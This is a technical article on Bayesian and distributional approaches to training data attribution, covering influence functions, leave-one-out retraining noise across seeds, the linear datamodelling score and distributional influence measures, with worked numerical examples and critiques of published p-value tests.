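# Bayesian and distributional approaches to training data attribution

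## Leave-one-out influence and the randomness of training

Training data attribution estimates how a machine learning model's behaviour depends on particular training examples. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes its use in selecting data, tracing a language model's factual claims back to their sources, studying poisoning attacks and putting a value on data. Training a neural network is random, so two runs on identical data usually produce different models. Classical attribution methods treat training as a procedure that turns a dataset into one definite model, whereas Bayesian and distributional approaches treat the trained model as a random draw and describe an example's influence as a change in a probability distribution.

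The most direct way to find out what a training example did is leave-one-out retraining, which means removing the example, training again and comparing the two models. The models are compared on a measurement, written m, which is usually the loss on one test input (a penalty for wrong predictions, so lower is better). The removal effect of an example is the measurement without it minus the measurement with it. If the test loss is 0.50 with the example and 0.53 without, the removal effect is +0.03, so the example helped. A negative removal effect on a loss means the model does better without the example.

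Papers use different sign conventions for influence. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (Nguyen, Seo and Oh, 2023) subtracts the measurement with the example from the measurement without it. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) subtracts in the opposite order, so a helpful example gets a negative number instead of a positive one. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) scores the effect of giving an example more weight, which also gives helpful examples negative scores. From here on, "removal effect" always means the measurement without the example minus the measurement with it.

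### Estimating the effect without retraining

Measuring every removal effect in a dataset of N examples takes N further training runs, which is out of the question for large models. The best-known shortcut is the influence function, a tool from robust statistics that Koh and Liang brought into deep learning in 2017. Write $\theta$ for the model's parameters, $\ell_k(\theta)$ for the loss on training example k, and $L(\theta)$ for the mean of all N training losses. Suppose that training finds the parameters $\theta^*$ that minimise L. Now lower the weight of example k gradually, by minimising $L(\theta) - \varepsilon\,\ell_k(\theta)$. At $\varepsilon = 0$ the example has its full weight, and at $\varepsilon = 1/N$ it is gone. At each minimum the gradient, the vector of slopes, is zero:

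$$\nabla L(\theta) - \varepsilon \nabla \ell_k(\theta) = 0.$$

Differentiating this condition with respect to $\varepsilon$ at $\varepsilon = 0$ gives $H r = \nabla \ell_k$. Here H is the Hessian of L, the matrix of its second derivatives at $\theta^*$, and r is the response, the derivative of the final parameters as the example's weight falls. Multiplying the response by 1/N gives the approximate shift in the parameters, and multiplying by the gradient of m turns that shift into a change in the measurement:

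$$m(\theta^*_{\text{without } k}) - m(\theta^*) \approx \frac{1}{N}\, \nabla m(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_k(\theta^*).$$

The right-hand side is the influence function. Its last factor, $\nabla \ell_k$, points in the direction in which the loss on example k rises fastest, which is roughly the direction the parameters move when that example is removed. The inverse Hessian makes this movement larger in directions where the mean loss curves little and smaller where it curves sharply. The formula is nearly exact when the model is the average $\bar{x}$ of N numbers, fitted by least squares. It predicts that dropping the number $x_k$ shifts the average by $(\bar{x} - x_k)/N$, and the true shift is $(\bar{x} - x_k)/(N-1)$.

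The derivation assumes that L has a single minimum, that training reaches it, and that H is invertible there. The phrase "the model trained without example k" refers to a single set of parameters only under these assumptions. Logistic regression with a quadratic penalty on the parameters satisfies them. Neural networks generally do not, because their losses have many minima, practitioners often stop training early, and the Hessian may have no inverse. Damping, the usual fix for a Hessian with no inverse, adds a small multiple of the identity matrix to H. For a model with p parameters, the Hessian has p² entries and inverting it takes on the order of p³ operations, so large-scale work relies on approximations to it.

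In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, an early and much-cited criticism of the method, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) compared influence estimates with the results of retraining. On Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, they could compute the Hessian exactly. The rank correlation between estimate and retraining was 0.97 for a network trained with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.508 for one trained without it. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the correlation for the test image with the highest loss was 0.87 for a convolutional network of 2,600 parameters and 0.22 for the much deeper ResNet-50. The estimates did better on the CIFAR-10 photographs, where the linear correlation for the highest-loss test image was above 0.6 for four of five networks. On ImageNet, with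 1.2 million training images, the rank and linear correlations were both below 0.15 for each of two test images.

The ImageNet figure is weaker evidence than it looks because the reference was unreliable. Basu and colleagues continued training from the trained parameters for two more passes over the data, about 5% of the original training time, instead of retraining from scratch. When they ran the same two passes without removing any images, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. Changes of that size can hide the effect of removing one image. Basu and colleagues suggested that removing groups of examples might give a more reliable reference.

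Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, took the mismatch apart. They traced it to five sources:

- Retraining starts from random parameters, while the influence function describes a change around the parameters already found.
- Damping holds the new parameters close to the old ones.
- The network had not finished training, so retraining also picks up the effect of training for longer.
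- The formula is only a first-order approximation.
- The solver that applies the inverse Hessian makes errors of its own.

The starting point, the damping and the unfinished training accounted for most of the gap between influence functions and leave-one-out retraining across classification, regression, image reconstruction and language modelling. Basu and colleagues had found, in a narrower set of experiments, that the choice of starting point mattered little. Bae and colleagues then defined a different target, the effect of removing an example while keeping the model's predictions close to those of the trained model, and influence functions matched it well.

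Influence functions in neural networks have a different estimand (the quantity a method is meant to estimate) from the outcome of retraining from scratch. A low correlation with retraining may therefore reflect this difference more than a bad calculation. That makes the scores easier to defend, but less useful to someone who wants to know what deleting a document would do, since that is a question about retraining.

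Deng and colleagues still list many minima, unfinished training, the amount of computation required and randomness between runs among the method's open problems. The scores do carry information, however. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, retrained GPT-2-type language models on controlled splits of the data and found that the top-ranked examples were relevant on average, though they did not always have the property being tested.

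Unrolled differentiation does not assume that training has reached a minimum. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure, adjusts the parameters in many small steps, each based on a batch of examples, and the formula for each step contains the weights of the examples in its batch. Applying the chain rule through all the steps of a run therefore shows how that run's final parameters respond to the weight of example k. *Bergson* (2026) presents an open-source attribution library that includes a version that works backwards through the entire training process. According to Mlodozeniec and colleagues, unrolled differentiation tends to outperform influence functions in experiments but needs more computing resources, although a recursion run alongside training can keep memory use from growing with the length of the run. The result applies to one run, with its starting parameters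 and sequence of batches fixed.

### Why one dataset gives many models

A network's parameters start at random values, and the training program shuffles the examples into batches at random. Each step starts from the parameters the previous step produced, so a different initialization or batch order changes the path of training, and if the loss has many minima, the paths may never converge. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, adds more variation, as does rounding in floating-point arithmetic. The dataset alone therefore does not determine the trained model, although the dataset and the seed (the number that starts the random generator) together can if the software and hardware are deterministic.

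Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, measured the effect of one row of text on training. They trained 32 GPT-2 models of 124 million parameters, using four conditions with eight seeds each. Runs with the same seed were bit-identical until step 200 of 9,536, when they replaced one row of a 256-row batch with text containing a short passage in all but the comparison runs. Fifty steps later, models that had seen one of two prose passages predicted it better than models that had seen the other, by 0.039 and 0.044 nats (the unit of the loss), at all eight seeds. By the end of training they could no longer detect either difference, though the design was sensitive enough to detect an effect of the original size only for the first passage.

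Speck and Shepard used the same runs to compare the effect of the inserted row with that of the seed. They moved in a straight line from one finished model's parameters to another's and recorded how far the loss rose on the way. The rise averaged 0.15 nats between a run with the inserted row and its twin, and 4.93 nats between two untouched runs with different seeds. That ratio exaggerates the difference in behaviour, because two networks can compute nearly the same thing with their internal units arranged differently. Speck and Shepard found signs of such rearrangement.

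With the seed fixed, a training set determines a single model, but the measured effect of removing an example is specific to that seed, so researchers often repeat the comparison with different seeds. *LoRIF* (2026) does this for 50 examples from a set of 1,024 short texts. For each of 50 seeds, it trains one model on all the texts and 50 models that each leave out one of the examples, with matched starting parameters and batches, for a total of 2,550 training runs.

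Two objects can replace the missing function. One is the distribution of trained models, which is the probability distribution over final parameters that a training recipe and a dataset produce when the seed varies. Each run draws one model from it. The distribution depends on the recipe as well as the data, so changing the learning rate or the number of steps can alter it even if the dataset stays the same.

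Bayes' rule gives the posterior as $p(\theta \mid D) = p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)/p(D)$, where $p(\theta)$ is the prior belief about the parameters and $p(D \mid \theta)$ is the probability of the data $D$ under those parameters. The formula includes neither a seed nor a training procedure, so it doesn't determine whether repeated training samples from the posterior.

To see how randomness in training changes the effect of removing an example, suppose we train five models with the example and five without it, each with its own seed, and record each model's loss on one test input.

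| Pair | Loss with the example | Loss without it | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.53 | +0.03 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.63 | +0.21 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.44 | −0.17 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.56 | +0.09 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.49 | −0.06 |
| Mean | 0.51 | 0.53 | +0.02 |

Someone who trained only pair 2 would call the example very helpful, while someone who trained only pair 3 would call it harmful. The pairing is arbitrary, and of the 25 possible pairs with one model from each column, 15 give a positive effect and 10 a negative one. The mean effect is +0.02, but the losses within each column have a standard deviation of about 0.07, so the standard error of the mean effect is about 0.046. Reducing that error to 0.01, half the mean effect, would take about 105 runs per column.

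Because training is random, there are also several quantities an attribution method might estimate. These include the effect of removing a training example in one run with the seed held fixed, the average effect over seeds, and the change in the whole distribution of losses, including its spread. An estimate can be accurate for one of these and wrong for another, so anyone testing an attribution method has to specify which one they are comparing it against.

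### Testing on subsets: the linear datamodelling score

Removing many examples at once gives a stronger signal, and the most common test of attribution methods relies on this. The test, called the linear datamodelling score (LDS), comes from *TRAK* (2023), a paper on attribution for large models. The tester draws random subsets of the training data, often half of it each time, trains a model on each subset and records the measurement for a chosen test input. The attribution method predicts the result for each subset by summing the estimated removal effects of the examples left out. (Many papers instead sum the scores of the examples kept in, with the opposite sign, which gives the same ranking.) The LDS is the rank correlation between predicted and recorded values, usually averaged over many test inputs. A score of 1 means the method ranked every subset correctly, and 0 means its ranking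 was unrelated to the outcome. Using 100 subsets of half the data, Zhu and Cangelosi report scores for influence functions between 0.43 on food photographs and 0.50 on MNIST.

Training randomness also matters here, because with a single model per subset, part of the recorded variation is noise that no method could predict. The scores in *TRAK* are lower with one model per subset than with the average of five. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) retrains several times on each subset for the same reason. *RL-IF* (2026) studies online reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from data it generates during training. The paper describes the signal from single examples as extremely weak against the noise, and therefore adds an LDS test with 100 subsets and 32 independent runs for each.

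A good LDS is only indirect evidence about any one example. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) notes that the score assesses how useful additive attributions are for prediction, and that removal effects need not add up. If a dataset contains the same document twice, removing either copy may change almost nothing while removing both changes a great deal. Two correct removal effects near zero would then sum to a wrong prediction for every subset that lacks both copies. Errors in single scores can also cancel when each sum includes thousands of scores, so a method can rank subsets well while misjudging many of the examples in them.

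## Attribution scores as random variables

Directly measuring the effect of one training example often gives a different answer for each seed. In *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, Karthikeyan K and Søgaard (2021) trained small convolutional networks on 1,000 handwritten zeros and ones from MNIST, and others on about 800 handwritten letters (A or B) from CoMNIST. For each of 200 test images, they computed the effect of removing each training image, then repeated the work from a different random initialisation with everything else fixed. The linear correlation between the two lists of effects averaged 0.043 on MNIST and 0.008 on CoMNIST. The top tenths of the two lists overlapped by 19% and 12%, compared with 10% expected by chance. Changing only the order of the training data gave correlations of 0.112 and 0.004. Influence functions did no better, even with an exact Hessian.

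Karthikeyan K and Søgaard advised researchers to report expected scores, meaning the average over models with different seeds. To test this, they compared average scores from two separate sets of 20 models. For TracIn, which adds up products of training and test gradients at saved checkpoints, the correlation on MNIST rose from 0.811 between single models to 0.939 between averages. For leave-one-out, it rose from 0.238 to 0.595 on MNIST but stayed near zero on CoMNIST. For influence functions, it stayed near zero on both datasets. Karthikeyan K and Søgaard concluded that leave-one-out retraining is a poor standard for judging other methods, and proposed testing instead whether a method can find training examples that an attacker has poisoned.

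### A score with a mean and a variance

An average does not show how much the score varies around it. Nguyen and colleagues gave the first explicitly Bayesian formulation of the problem, in which the score itself is a random variable. In the notation used so far, with m as the loss on one test example, the score of training example k is

$$\tau_k = m(\theta_{-k}) - m(\theta), \qquad \theta \sim p(\theta \mid D), \quad \theta_{-k} \sim p(\theta \mid D_{-k}).$$

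Here $D_{-k}$ is the dataset without example k. The score is the removal effect from the first section, except that both models are now random draws. If the draws are independent, the variance of the score is the sum of the variances of the two models' losses. In the earlier table of five pairs of runs, each column of losses has a variance of about 0.005, so a single removal effect has a standard deviation of about 0.10 around a mean of 0.02.

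The signal-to-noise ratio of a train-test pair is the size of its mean effect divided by the standard deviation of the effect, which is 0.2 in that table. When the ratio is well above 1, almost any two runs agree on whether the example helped. Nguyen and colleagues compare the standard deviation with the average absolute effect, $\mathbb{E}|\tau|$. This is a more lenient test because an example whose mean effect is zero still produces effects of both signs, and if these are normally distributed, their average absolute size is 0.8 standard deviations.

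To sample these scores, Nguyen and colleagues trained each network ten times and saved its parameters after each of the last five passes over the data. This gave 50 draws with the example and 50 without it. They removed an example by setting its loss to zero during training. The ten runs started from different random parameters in one set of experiments and from the same parameters in the other, where only the composition of the batches varied.

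Bayesian deep learning often treats separately trained networks and late checkpoints as approximate draws from a posterior, which gives the method its name. Strictly, they are draws from the distribution of trained models, and the method does not check how close that distribution is to the posterior. The argument about noise holds either way, since it requires only that the removal effect varies from draw to draw. Nguyen and colleagues also mention a variant that holds the existing model fixed and treats only the retrained one as random. This variant suits someone who wants to explain a model already in use, but the score is still random because retraining can produce many different models.

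### What the experiments found

The datasets were small enough to cover every train-test pair. One had 150 training and 900 test images from three MNIST digit classes, or 135,000 pairs. The other had 500 training and 500 test images from CIFAR-10, or 250,000 pairs. Even so, one configuration on the MNIST subset takes 1,510 training runs, with ten on the full subset and ten with each training image removed.

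For each pair, Nguyen and colleagues ran a Student t-test of the hypothesis that the mean effect is zero. With T = 50 draws on each side, they crossed every draw without the example with every draw that included it, took the sample variance s² of the resulting T² differences, and computed

$$t = \frac{\bar{\tau}}{\sqrt{s^2/T^2}},$$

up to a sign that does not matter for the test. The p-value is the probability of a t at least this far from zero if the true mean effect were zero, so a large p-value means that the test cannot tell the effect from noise. Nguyen and colleagues applied the same test to the scores from influence functions and two simpler methods. Grad-Dot multiplies the gradient of the training loss by the gradient of the test loss and leaves out the Hessian, and Grad-Cos takes the cosine of the angle between those gradients. These are the mean p-values over all pairs for a two-layer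 convolutional network:

| Data | What varied | Leave-one-out | Influence function | Grad-Dot | Grad-Cos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 classes | Initialisation | 0.331 | 0.352 | 0.363 | 0.003 |
| MNIST, 3 classes | Batch order only | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Initialisation | 0.692 | 0.575 | 0.587 | 0.356 |
| CIFAR-10 | Batch order only | 0.487 | 0.484 | 0.517 | 0.236 |

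Nguyen and colleagues conclude that initialisation is the larger source of noise. The difference is large on MNIST and much smaller on CIFAR-10, where the network had memorised its 500 training images and classified only about 38% of the test images correctly. They also regard Grad-Cos as overconfident, because its scores are stable across seeds even when the true effects vary. Stable scores therefore don't show that a method is measuring the effect of removal.

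They report that noise grows with model complexity. On MNIST with only batch order varying, the mean p-value for leave-one-out rises from 0.025 for the two-layer network to 0.370 for a three-layer network and 0.786 for a vision transformer fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The 0.370 is doubtful because the appendix lists it under varying initialisation. If the appendix is right, it should be compared with the two-layer network's 0.331 under varying initialisation, and the third layer made little difference. The transformer also differs from the other two networks in that it started from pretrained weights, and it had slightly fewer trainable parameters than the three-layer network. A pretrained model may depend less on any one of the 150 training images, which would raise the p-values by shrinking the effects.

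The evidence on dataset size is mixed. With initialisation varying, the mean p-value on MNIST rose from 0.058 for 30 training images to 0.714 for 90, then fell to 0.331 for 150. On CIFAR-10 it stayed between 0.54 and 0.70 from 100 images to 600. A smaller check on the full 60,000-image MNIST training set, using a sample of 100 training and 10 test images, gave 0.761.

None of the tested methods produced mean scores that correlated with the leave-one-out means. Nguyen and colleagues' formula for the influence function has a minus sign because it describes adding weight to an example. A good estimate would therefore correlate negatively with their leave-one-out score, so the sign can't explain a correlation near zero. The estimates did agree with the effect of one more training step on the example, which is a small local change to a finished model. This fits Bae and colleagues' finding that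 influence functions measure something other than the effect of retraining.

Noise also affected a practical task, the search for labelling errors. Nguyen and colleagues gave a random tenth of the training images wrong labels, then ranked all the images by each one's estimated influence on itself, a common method for this task. The share of wrong labels found near the top of the list varied widely from one draw of the model to another.

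### Trusting only the low-noise pairs

Nguyen and colleagues recommend treating scores as distributions and trusting them only for pairs whose effect is consistent across draws. They write that attribution cannot be used where no such pairs exist. These pairs were rare but appeared in most of the experiments with convolutional networks, while the experiments with the transformer had almost none.

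These pairs are hard to find. Identifying them by leave-one-out requires repeated retraining for every candidate example, which makes an estimate unnecessary. An alternative that takes less compute would be to measure how much a method's own scores vary across several models trained on the full dataset. The standard deviations from influence functions and Grad-Dot tracked those from leave-one-out, but the p-values did not, because a p-value also depends on the mean. An estimated standard deviation can therefore identify a pair as noisy without showing whether its effect is large relative to the noise.

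The correlation between estimated and true means was higher among low-noise pairs, those with a leave-one-out p-value of at most 0.05, than among all pairs, but it was still weak. Noise in the reference therefore probably explains only part of the disagreement.

### How far the p-values can be trusted

A p-value depends on the number of runs as well as on the pair, so a high p-value may mean only that there were too few runs. The example in the five-run table has a t of about 0.4 with a correct standard error. With the roughly 105 runs per column from the earlier calculation, t would reach 2 and the pair would count as significant, though its signal-to-noise ratio would still be 0.2.

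A low p-value is equally weak evidence of low noise. With T = 50, a mean effect of only 0.04 standard deviations reaches the 0.05 threshold under the printed formula. Such an effect would be almost invisible in any single comparison, which is the opposite of the condition that Nguyen and colleagues set for trusting a score. Testing so many pairs also adds false positives. If no training image had any effect, a valid test at that threshold would still flag about 6,750 of the 135,000 MNIST pairs.

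Nguyen and colleagues report in the appendix that p-values fall as more checkpoints enter the calculation, and they interpret this as greater stability. But p-values for any real effect tend to fall as data accumulate, and this formula exaggerates the drop. Copying every checkpoint five times would add no information but would multiply t by about five. The mean p-value for batch order on CIFAR-10 may also depend on the number of checkpoints. It is 0.487 in one table and 0.623 in another. The second table's caption describes draws from separate runs without the extra checkpoints, but the appendix labels the 0.623 as including them.

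The exaggeration comes from dividing by T². The 2,500 crossed differences are built from only 100 draws, and each draw appears in 50 of them. For independent draws, the variance of the mean effect is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{\tau}) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(m(\theta_{-k})) + \mathrm{Var}(m(\theta))}{T}.$$

Dividing by T² makes the standard error too small by a factor of $\sqrt{50}$, or about 7, which makes the p-values too low. For the five-run table, the formula would give a standard error of 0.019 instead of 0.046. Correlation between checkpoints increases this factor. If the five checkpoints of a run were nearly identical, each side would have only ten independent draws and the factor would be about 16.

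The way the test handles matched runs pushes p-values in the opposite direction. In the experiments that vary initialisation, Nguyen and colleagues describe training from each starting point both with and without the example. A starting point that leads to a high loss on some test image probably does so in both runs, and the shared part cancels when one run is subtracted from the other. The test instead crosses every draw with every other, which counts the shared variation as noise. With 50 independent checkpoints on each side, a correlation of 0.98 between matched losses would be enough to offset the wrong divisor. With only ten independent draws, the correlation would have to be 0.996.

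This upward bias seems to have been substantial. If all the draws were independent and the losses normal, the mean p-value from the printed formula would be about 0.09 for an example with no effect, and lower for examples with real effects. Yet the reported mean p-value for leave-one-out exceeds 0.5 in 12 of the 18 experiments in the appendix. Even with a correct test, the expected p-value is only 0.5 when no example has any effect. Chance can lift a single average above 0.5 because pairs in one experiment share the same runs, but it is unlikely to explain all 12. Either the matched runs were very strongly correlated or the calculation differed from the printed formula.

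The wrong divisor and the correlated checkpoints bias the p-values down, and the discarded matching biases them up, so we can't tell from the published figures what share of pairs has a reliable mean effect. A better test would average the five checkpoints within each run, subtract matched runs from each other, and apply a paired t-test to the ten differences. This would estimate the mean more accurately, but the result of a single retraining with a new seed would still vary by the full spread between seeds. The claim that one such retraining is a poor guide to the effect of one example does not depend on the t-test.

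### Later evidence

A noisy reference also weakens the finding that no method correlated with leave-one-out. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, work out how much training noise lowers a measured correlation. Let λ be the variance due to training noise divided by the variance of the true expected outcomes, and let R be the number of runs averaged for each outcome. The linear correlation that a tester measures is then

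$$\rho_{\text{measured}} = \frac{\rho_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}}.$$

Vary and colleagues apply this to models trained on random subsets of the data, as in the LDS. The median λ was 3.43 for an image classifier on CIFAR-10, 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and 0.19 for the language model BERT on a question-answering task. With λ = 3.43 and one run per subset, a perfect method would score only 0.48. Two runs per subset are enough to estimate λ and correct for it. λ should be much larger for leave-one-out, because removing one example changes the outcome far less than removing a large part of the data. If λ/R were 99, a perfect estimate of single-example effects would show a correlation of 0.1, which is hard to distinguish from the result of a method that doesn't work.

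With more runs and close matching, a correlation appears. *LoRIF* averaged leave-one-out effects and estimated scores over 50 matched seeds, and found a mean rank correlation across 487 test texts of 0.40 for its own method and 0.36 for an earlier one. The models and methods differ from those of Nguyen and colleagues, so this is not a replication, but it rules out a general claim that estimates carry no information about single removals. It also supports treating leave-one-out as noisy rather than invalid, though averaging away the noise takes a lot of compute. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) defines the target as the expected leave-one-out effect and warns that a stable estimate may take an extremely large number of samples.

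*f-INE* (2025) reports a measure of noise that does not automatically shrink as runs are added. For each training example, it divides the standard deviation of the score across seeds by the absolute value of the mean, which gives the inverse of the signal-to-noise ratio. The individual ratios are rough because they come from only three seeds. They measure the stability of the estimated scores, which can differ from the stability of true removal effects, as the Grad-Cos results show.

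Another response is to fix the seed. *MAGIC* (2025) proposes single-model attribution, which estimates how a particular trained model would have differed if only the weights of its training examples had changed. The estimate applies to one run, and Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, tested whether it also holds for others. They trained GPT-2-style models of 86 and 152 million parameters on web text and arithmetic, and used MAGIC to score blocks of text over short stretches of training. In four stretches of 100 steps, the scores predicted the results of retraining from the same checkpoint with an LDS between 0.86 and 0.99.

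Rankings of the same blocks had correlations between −0.01 and 0.09 across runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimisers. The scores were accurate within the stretches that Lee and colleagues validated, so poor estimation is unlikely to explain all of this disagreement. A block's effect appears to depend on the run it enters, and matching runs by seed cannot remove that kind of variation. Patterns across whole categories of data did carry over between runs. Worked examples and basic arithmetic facts were over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks in each run, even though the individual blocks changed.

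## Influence as a change in the distribution of trained models

If a training example's effect varies between training runs, comparing one run that includes the example with one that doesn't measures its effect only for those two runs. In a NeurIPS 2025 paper, Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose distributional training data attribution, which compares the distribution of models a training recipe could produce with the example to the distribution it could produce without it.

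### Definition and variants

Mlodozeniec and colleagues write the parameters that result from training on a dataset D as $\theta^*(D)$ and treat them as a random variable. The distribution of trained models, $\mu_D$, gives the probability that a run ends in any set S of parameter values:

$$\mu_D(S) = P(\theta^*(D) \in S).$$

Nobody can map this distribution for a network with millions of parameters, but the distribution of a single measurement m is much easier to estimate. If we train many models and record m for each, the values are draws from the distribution of the measurement, written $m_\#\mu_D$. The five losses in the "with the example" column of the first section's table are such draws.

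The distributional influence of example k is a difference between two of these distributions:

$$\text{DistInf}(k) = \Delta\big(m_\#\mu_D,\; m_\#\mu_{D_{-k}}\big).$$

Here Δ can be any function that measures how two distributions differ. Let X be the measurement of a model trained with the example and Y the measurement of one trained without it. Mlodozeniec and colleagues give three versions:

- Mean influence: $\mathbb{E}(Y) - \mathbb{E}(X)$
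- Variance influence: $\mathrm{Var}(Y) - \mathrm{Var}(X)$
- Wasserstein influence: $W_2(X, Y)$

They define mean influence with the opposite sign. With the sign used here, it is the expected removal effect, which is also the mean of the Bayesian score that Nguyen and colleagues defined. Beyond the mean, the two approaches differ: for an example that has no effect, the Bayesian score still varies from draw to draw, whereas all three versions of distributional influence are zero.

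An example's influence depends on the training recipe, because the recipe affects the distribution of trained models. Mlodozeniec and colleagues keep the number of training steps the same in most of their removal experiments, however much data they remove, so each remaining example comes up slightly more often. A recipe with a fixed number of passes over the data would take fewer steps after removal, and could give the same example a different influence.

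The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability must move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. The version written $W_2$ is the square root of the smallest possible mean squared distance moved. For two samples of equal size, sorting both lists and matching the values in order gives this minimum. In the five-run table, the sorted losses are 0.42, 0.47, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.61 with the example, and 0.44, 0.49, 0.53, 0.56 and 0.63 without it. The matched values differ by 0.01 to 0.03, and the Wasserstein distance is 0.021. The table's rows are paired arbitrarily, and matching them as printed would give a root-mean-square difference of 0.13.

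For two normal distributions the distance has a simple formula:

$$W_2^2 = (\text{difference in means})^2 + (\text{difference in standard deviations})^2.$$

Suppose the loss on a test input follows a normal distribution across training runs, with mean 0.50 and standard deviation 0.10. Removing example A lowers the mean to 0.45 without changing the standard deviation. Removing example B doubles the standard deviation without changing the mean.

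| Removed | Distribution of the loss | Mean influence | Variance influence | Wasserstein influence | Chance of a loss above 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | N(0.50, 0.10²) | | | | 2.3% |
| A | N(0.45, 0.10²) | −0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.6% |
| B | N(0.50, 0.20²) | 0 | +0.03 | 0.10 | 15.9% |

A has the larger influence when measured by the change in mean loss, and B has the larger influence when measured by Wasserstein distance. Someone who only wants a lower average loss would remove A and ignore B. But if they plan to train once and use the resulting model, they have good reason to keep B, because without it about one run in six ends with a loss above 0.70.

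### Examples that change the spread

In a small regression task on synthetic data, with one input and one output, Mlodozeniec and colleagues compared predictions at a test input from models trained on all the data with those from models trained without selected points. Removing the point they label x30 moved the mean prediction furthest. Removing x31 moved the mean only modestly but made the predictions much more scattered, so x31 ranked first by Wasserstein distance but not by change in the mean.

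Mlodozeniec and colleagues also used influence functions on MNIST, with a plain fully connected network, to choose training images whose removal should lower the variance of a measurement while changing its mean little. Retraining without those images had the predicted effect. The chosen images differed from those chosen for their effect on the mean. Mlodozeniec and colleagues suggest using variance influence to decide which data to add or remove to reduce a model's uncertainty. That would make separate runs agree more often, though they could still agree on a wrong answer.

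Their largest demonstration uses a latent diffusion model, a type of image generator, trained on the ArtBench collection of artworks. They trained five models with different seeds and ranked the training images by their estimated effect on the loss for a generated picture. The most and least influential images differed between Wasserstein influence, mean influence and the scores from a single model. The choice of measure therefore affects the ranking in a realistic setting, but the comparison does not establish which ranking best predicts the outcome of retraining.

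### Distributional LDS

The linear datamodelling score compares predicted and recorded outcomes of training on random subsets, and it already tests one version of distributional influence. Ranking subsets by their average outcome is the same as ranking them by mean influence, because subtracting the full-data average from every outcome doesn't change the ranks.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues introduce distributional LDS, the rank correlation, over subsets, between the influence measured by retraining and the influence an attribution method predicts. It replaces the difference in means with any other Δ. They drew 20 subsets, each with a random 10% of the data removed, and trained 50 models on each subset and another 50 on the full data, for a total of 1,050 runs for one dataset and network. The experiments in *TRAK* used 100 subsets, each with half the data removed.

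For each of the 50 full-data models, the attribution method uses unrolled differentiation or influence functions to estimate how far the measurement would shift if the model had been trained without the missing tenth. Adding these shifts to the original measurements gives 50 predicted measurements per subset, and the tester computes Δ between these and the original 50. Mlodozeniec and colleagues' theorems connect influence functions to the distributional definition under certain assumptions.

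A new score is useful only if it ranks data differently from the other measures. Mlodozeniec and colleagues checked this on MNIST and on UCI Concrete, a dataset for predicting the strength of concrete from eight properties. They measured the influence of the 20 subsets by retraining, then ranked the subsets by absolute mean influence and by each of the other two measures. The footrule distance in the table is the total number of places the subsets move between the two rankings, with a maximum of 200.

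| Data | Mean influence compared with | Footrule distance | Overlap of the top tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | Wasserstein influence | 27.4 | 47% |
| MNIST | Wasserstein influence | 32.2 | 54% |
| Concrete | Variance influence | 129.7 | 8% |
| MNIST | Variance influence | 106.3 | 11% |

The overlaps of about one half make the mean and Wasserstein rankings look more different than they are. The top tenth of 20 subsets is only two subsets, so a 50% overlap means that the rankings share one of the two on average, and swapping second and third place is enough to produce it. The footrule distances show that a subset typically moves by about one and a half places. This similarity is expected because the squared Wasserstein distance is the squared difference in means plus a term for the difference in shape, so the two measures nearly coincide when removing data mostly shifts the mean.

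Variance influence ranks the subsets very differently from mean influence. Two random orderings of 20 subsets would have an average overlap of 10% and an average footrule distance of 133, so the mean and variance rankings look unrelated on Concrete. On MNIST, the footrule distance is somewhat below the chance value. Part of the mismatch may come from signs. Variance influence is positive when the variance rises, so if the ranking kept the sign, a subset that greatly reduced the variance would come last despite its large effect.

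Noise is another possible cause. The variance of 50 normally distributed values has a standard error of about 20%. If removing a random tenth of the data changes the variance by less than that, the variance ranking is largely random, which would also explain why it overlaps with the mean ranking only at chance level. Ranking the same subsets twice, from separate sets of 50 runs, would show how much of the disagreement comes from noise.

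### Which methods predict the changes

Mlodozeniec and colleagues report that only unrolled differentiation managed to predict changes in variance. This is evidence that the variance ranking was not all noise, since no method can predict noise. A formula shows why the task is hard. If s is the predicted shift for each full-data model, the predicted change in variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(m + s) - \mathrm{Var}(m) = 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(m, s) + \mathrm{Var}(s).$$

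A method that predicts the same shift for every model predicts no change in variance, even if it gets the mean right. To predict a change in variance, a method has to identify which models would move up and which would move down. Influence functions give each model its own shift, calculated from the gradients and Hessian at the end of training. Unrolled differentiation also uses the path each training run took, which may explain its advantage.

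Influence functions successfully chose images that lowered the variance in the MNIST experiment, which seems to contradict this result, but the tasks differ. Choosing images with an extreme predicted effect can work even when the predictions are rough, whereas random subsets that each contain a tenth of the dataset have a similar mix of examples and may differ little in their effect on the variance. Influence functions may therefore be accurate enough to find examples with unusually large effects on the variance, but not to rank ordinary subsets.

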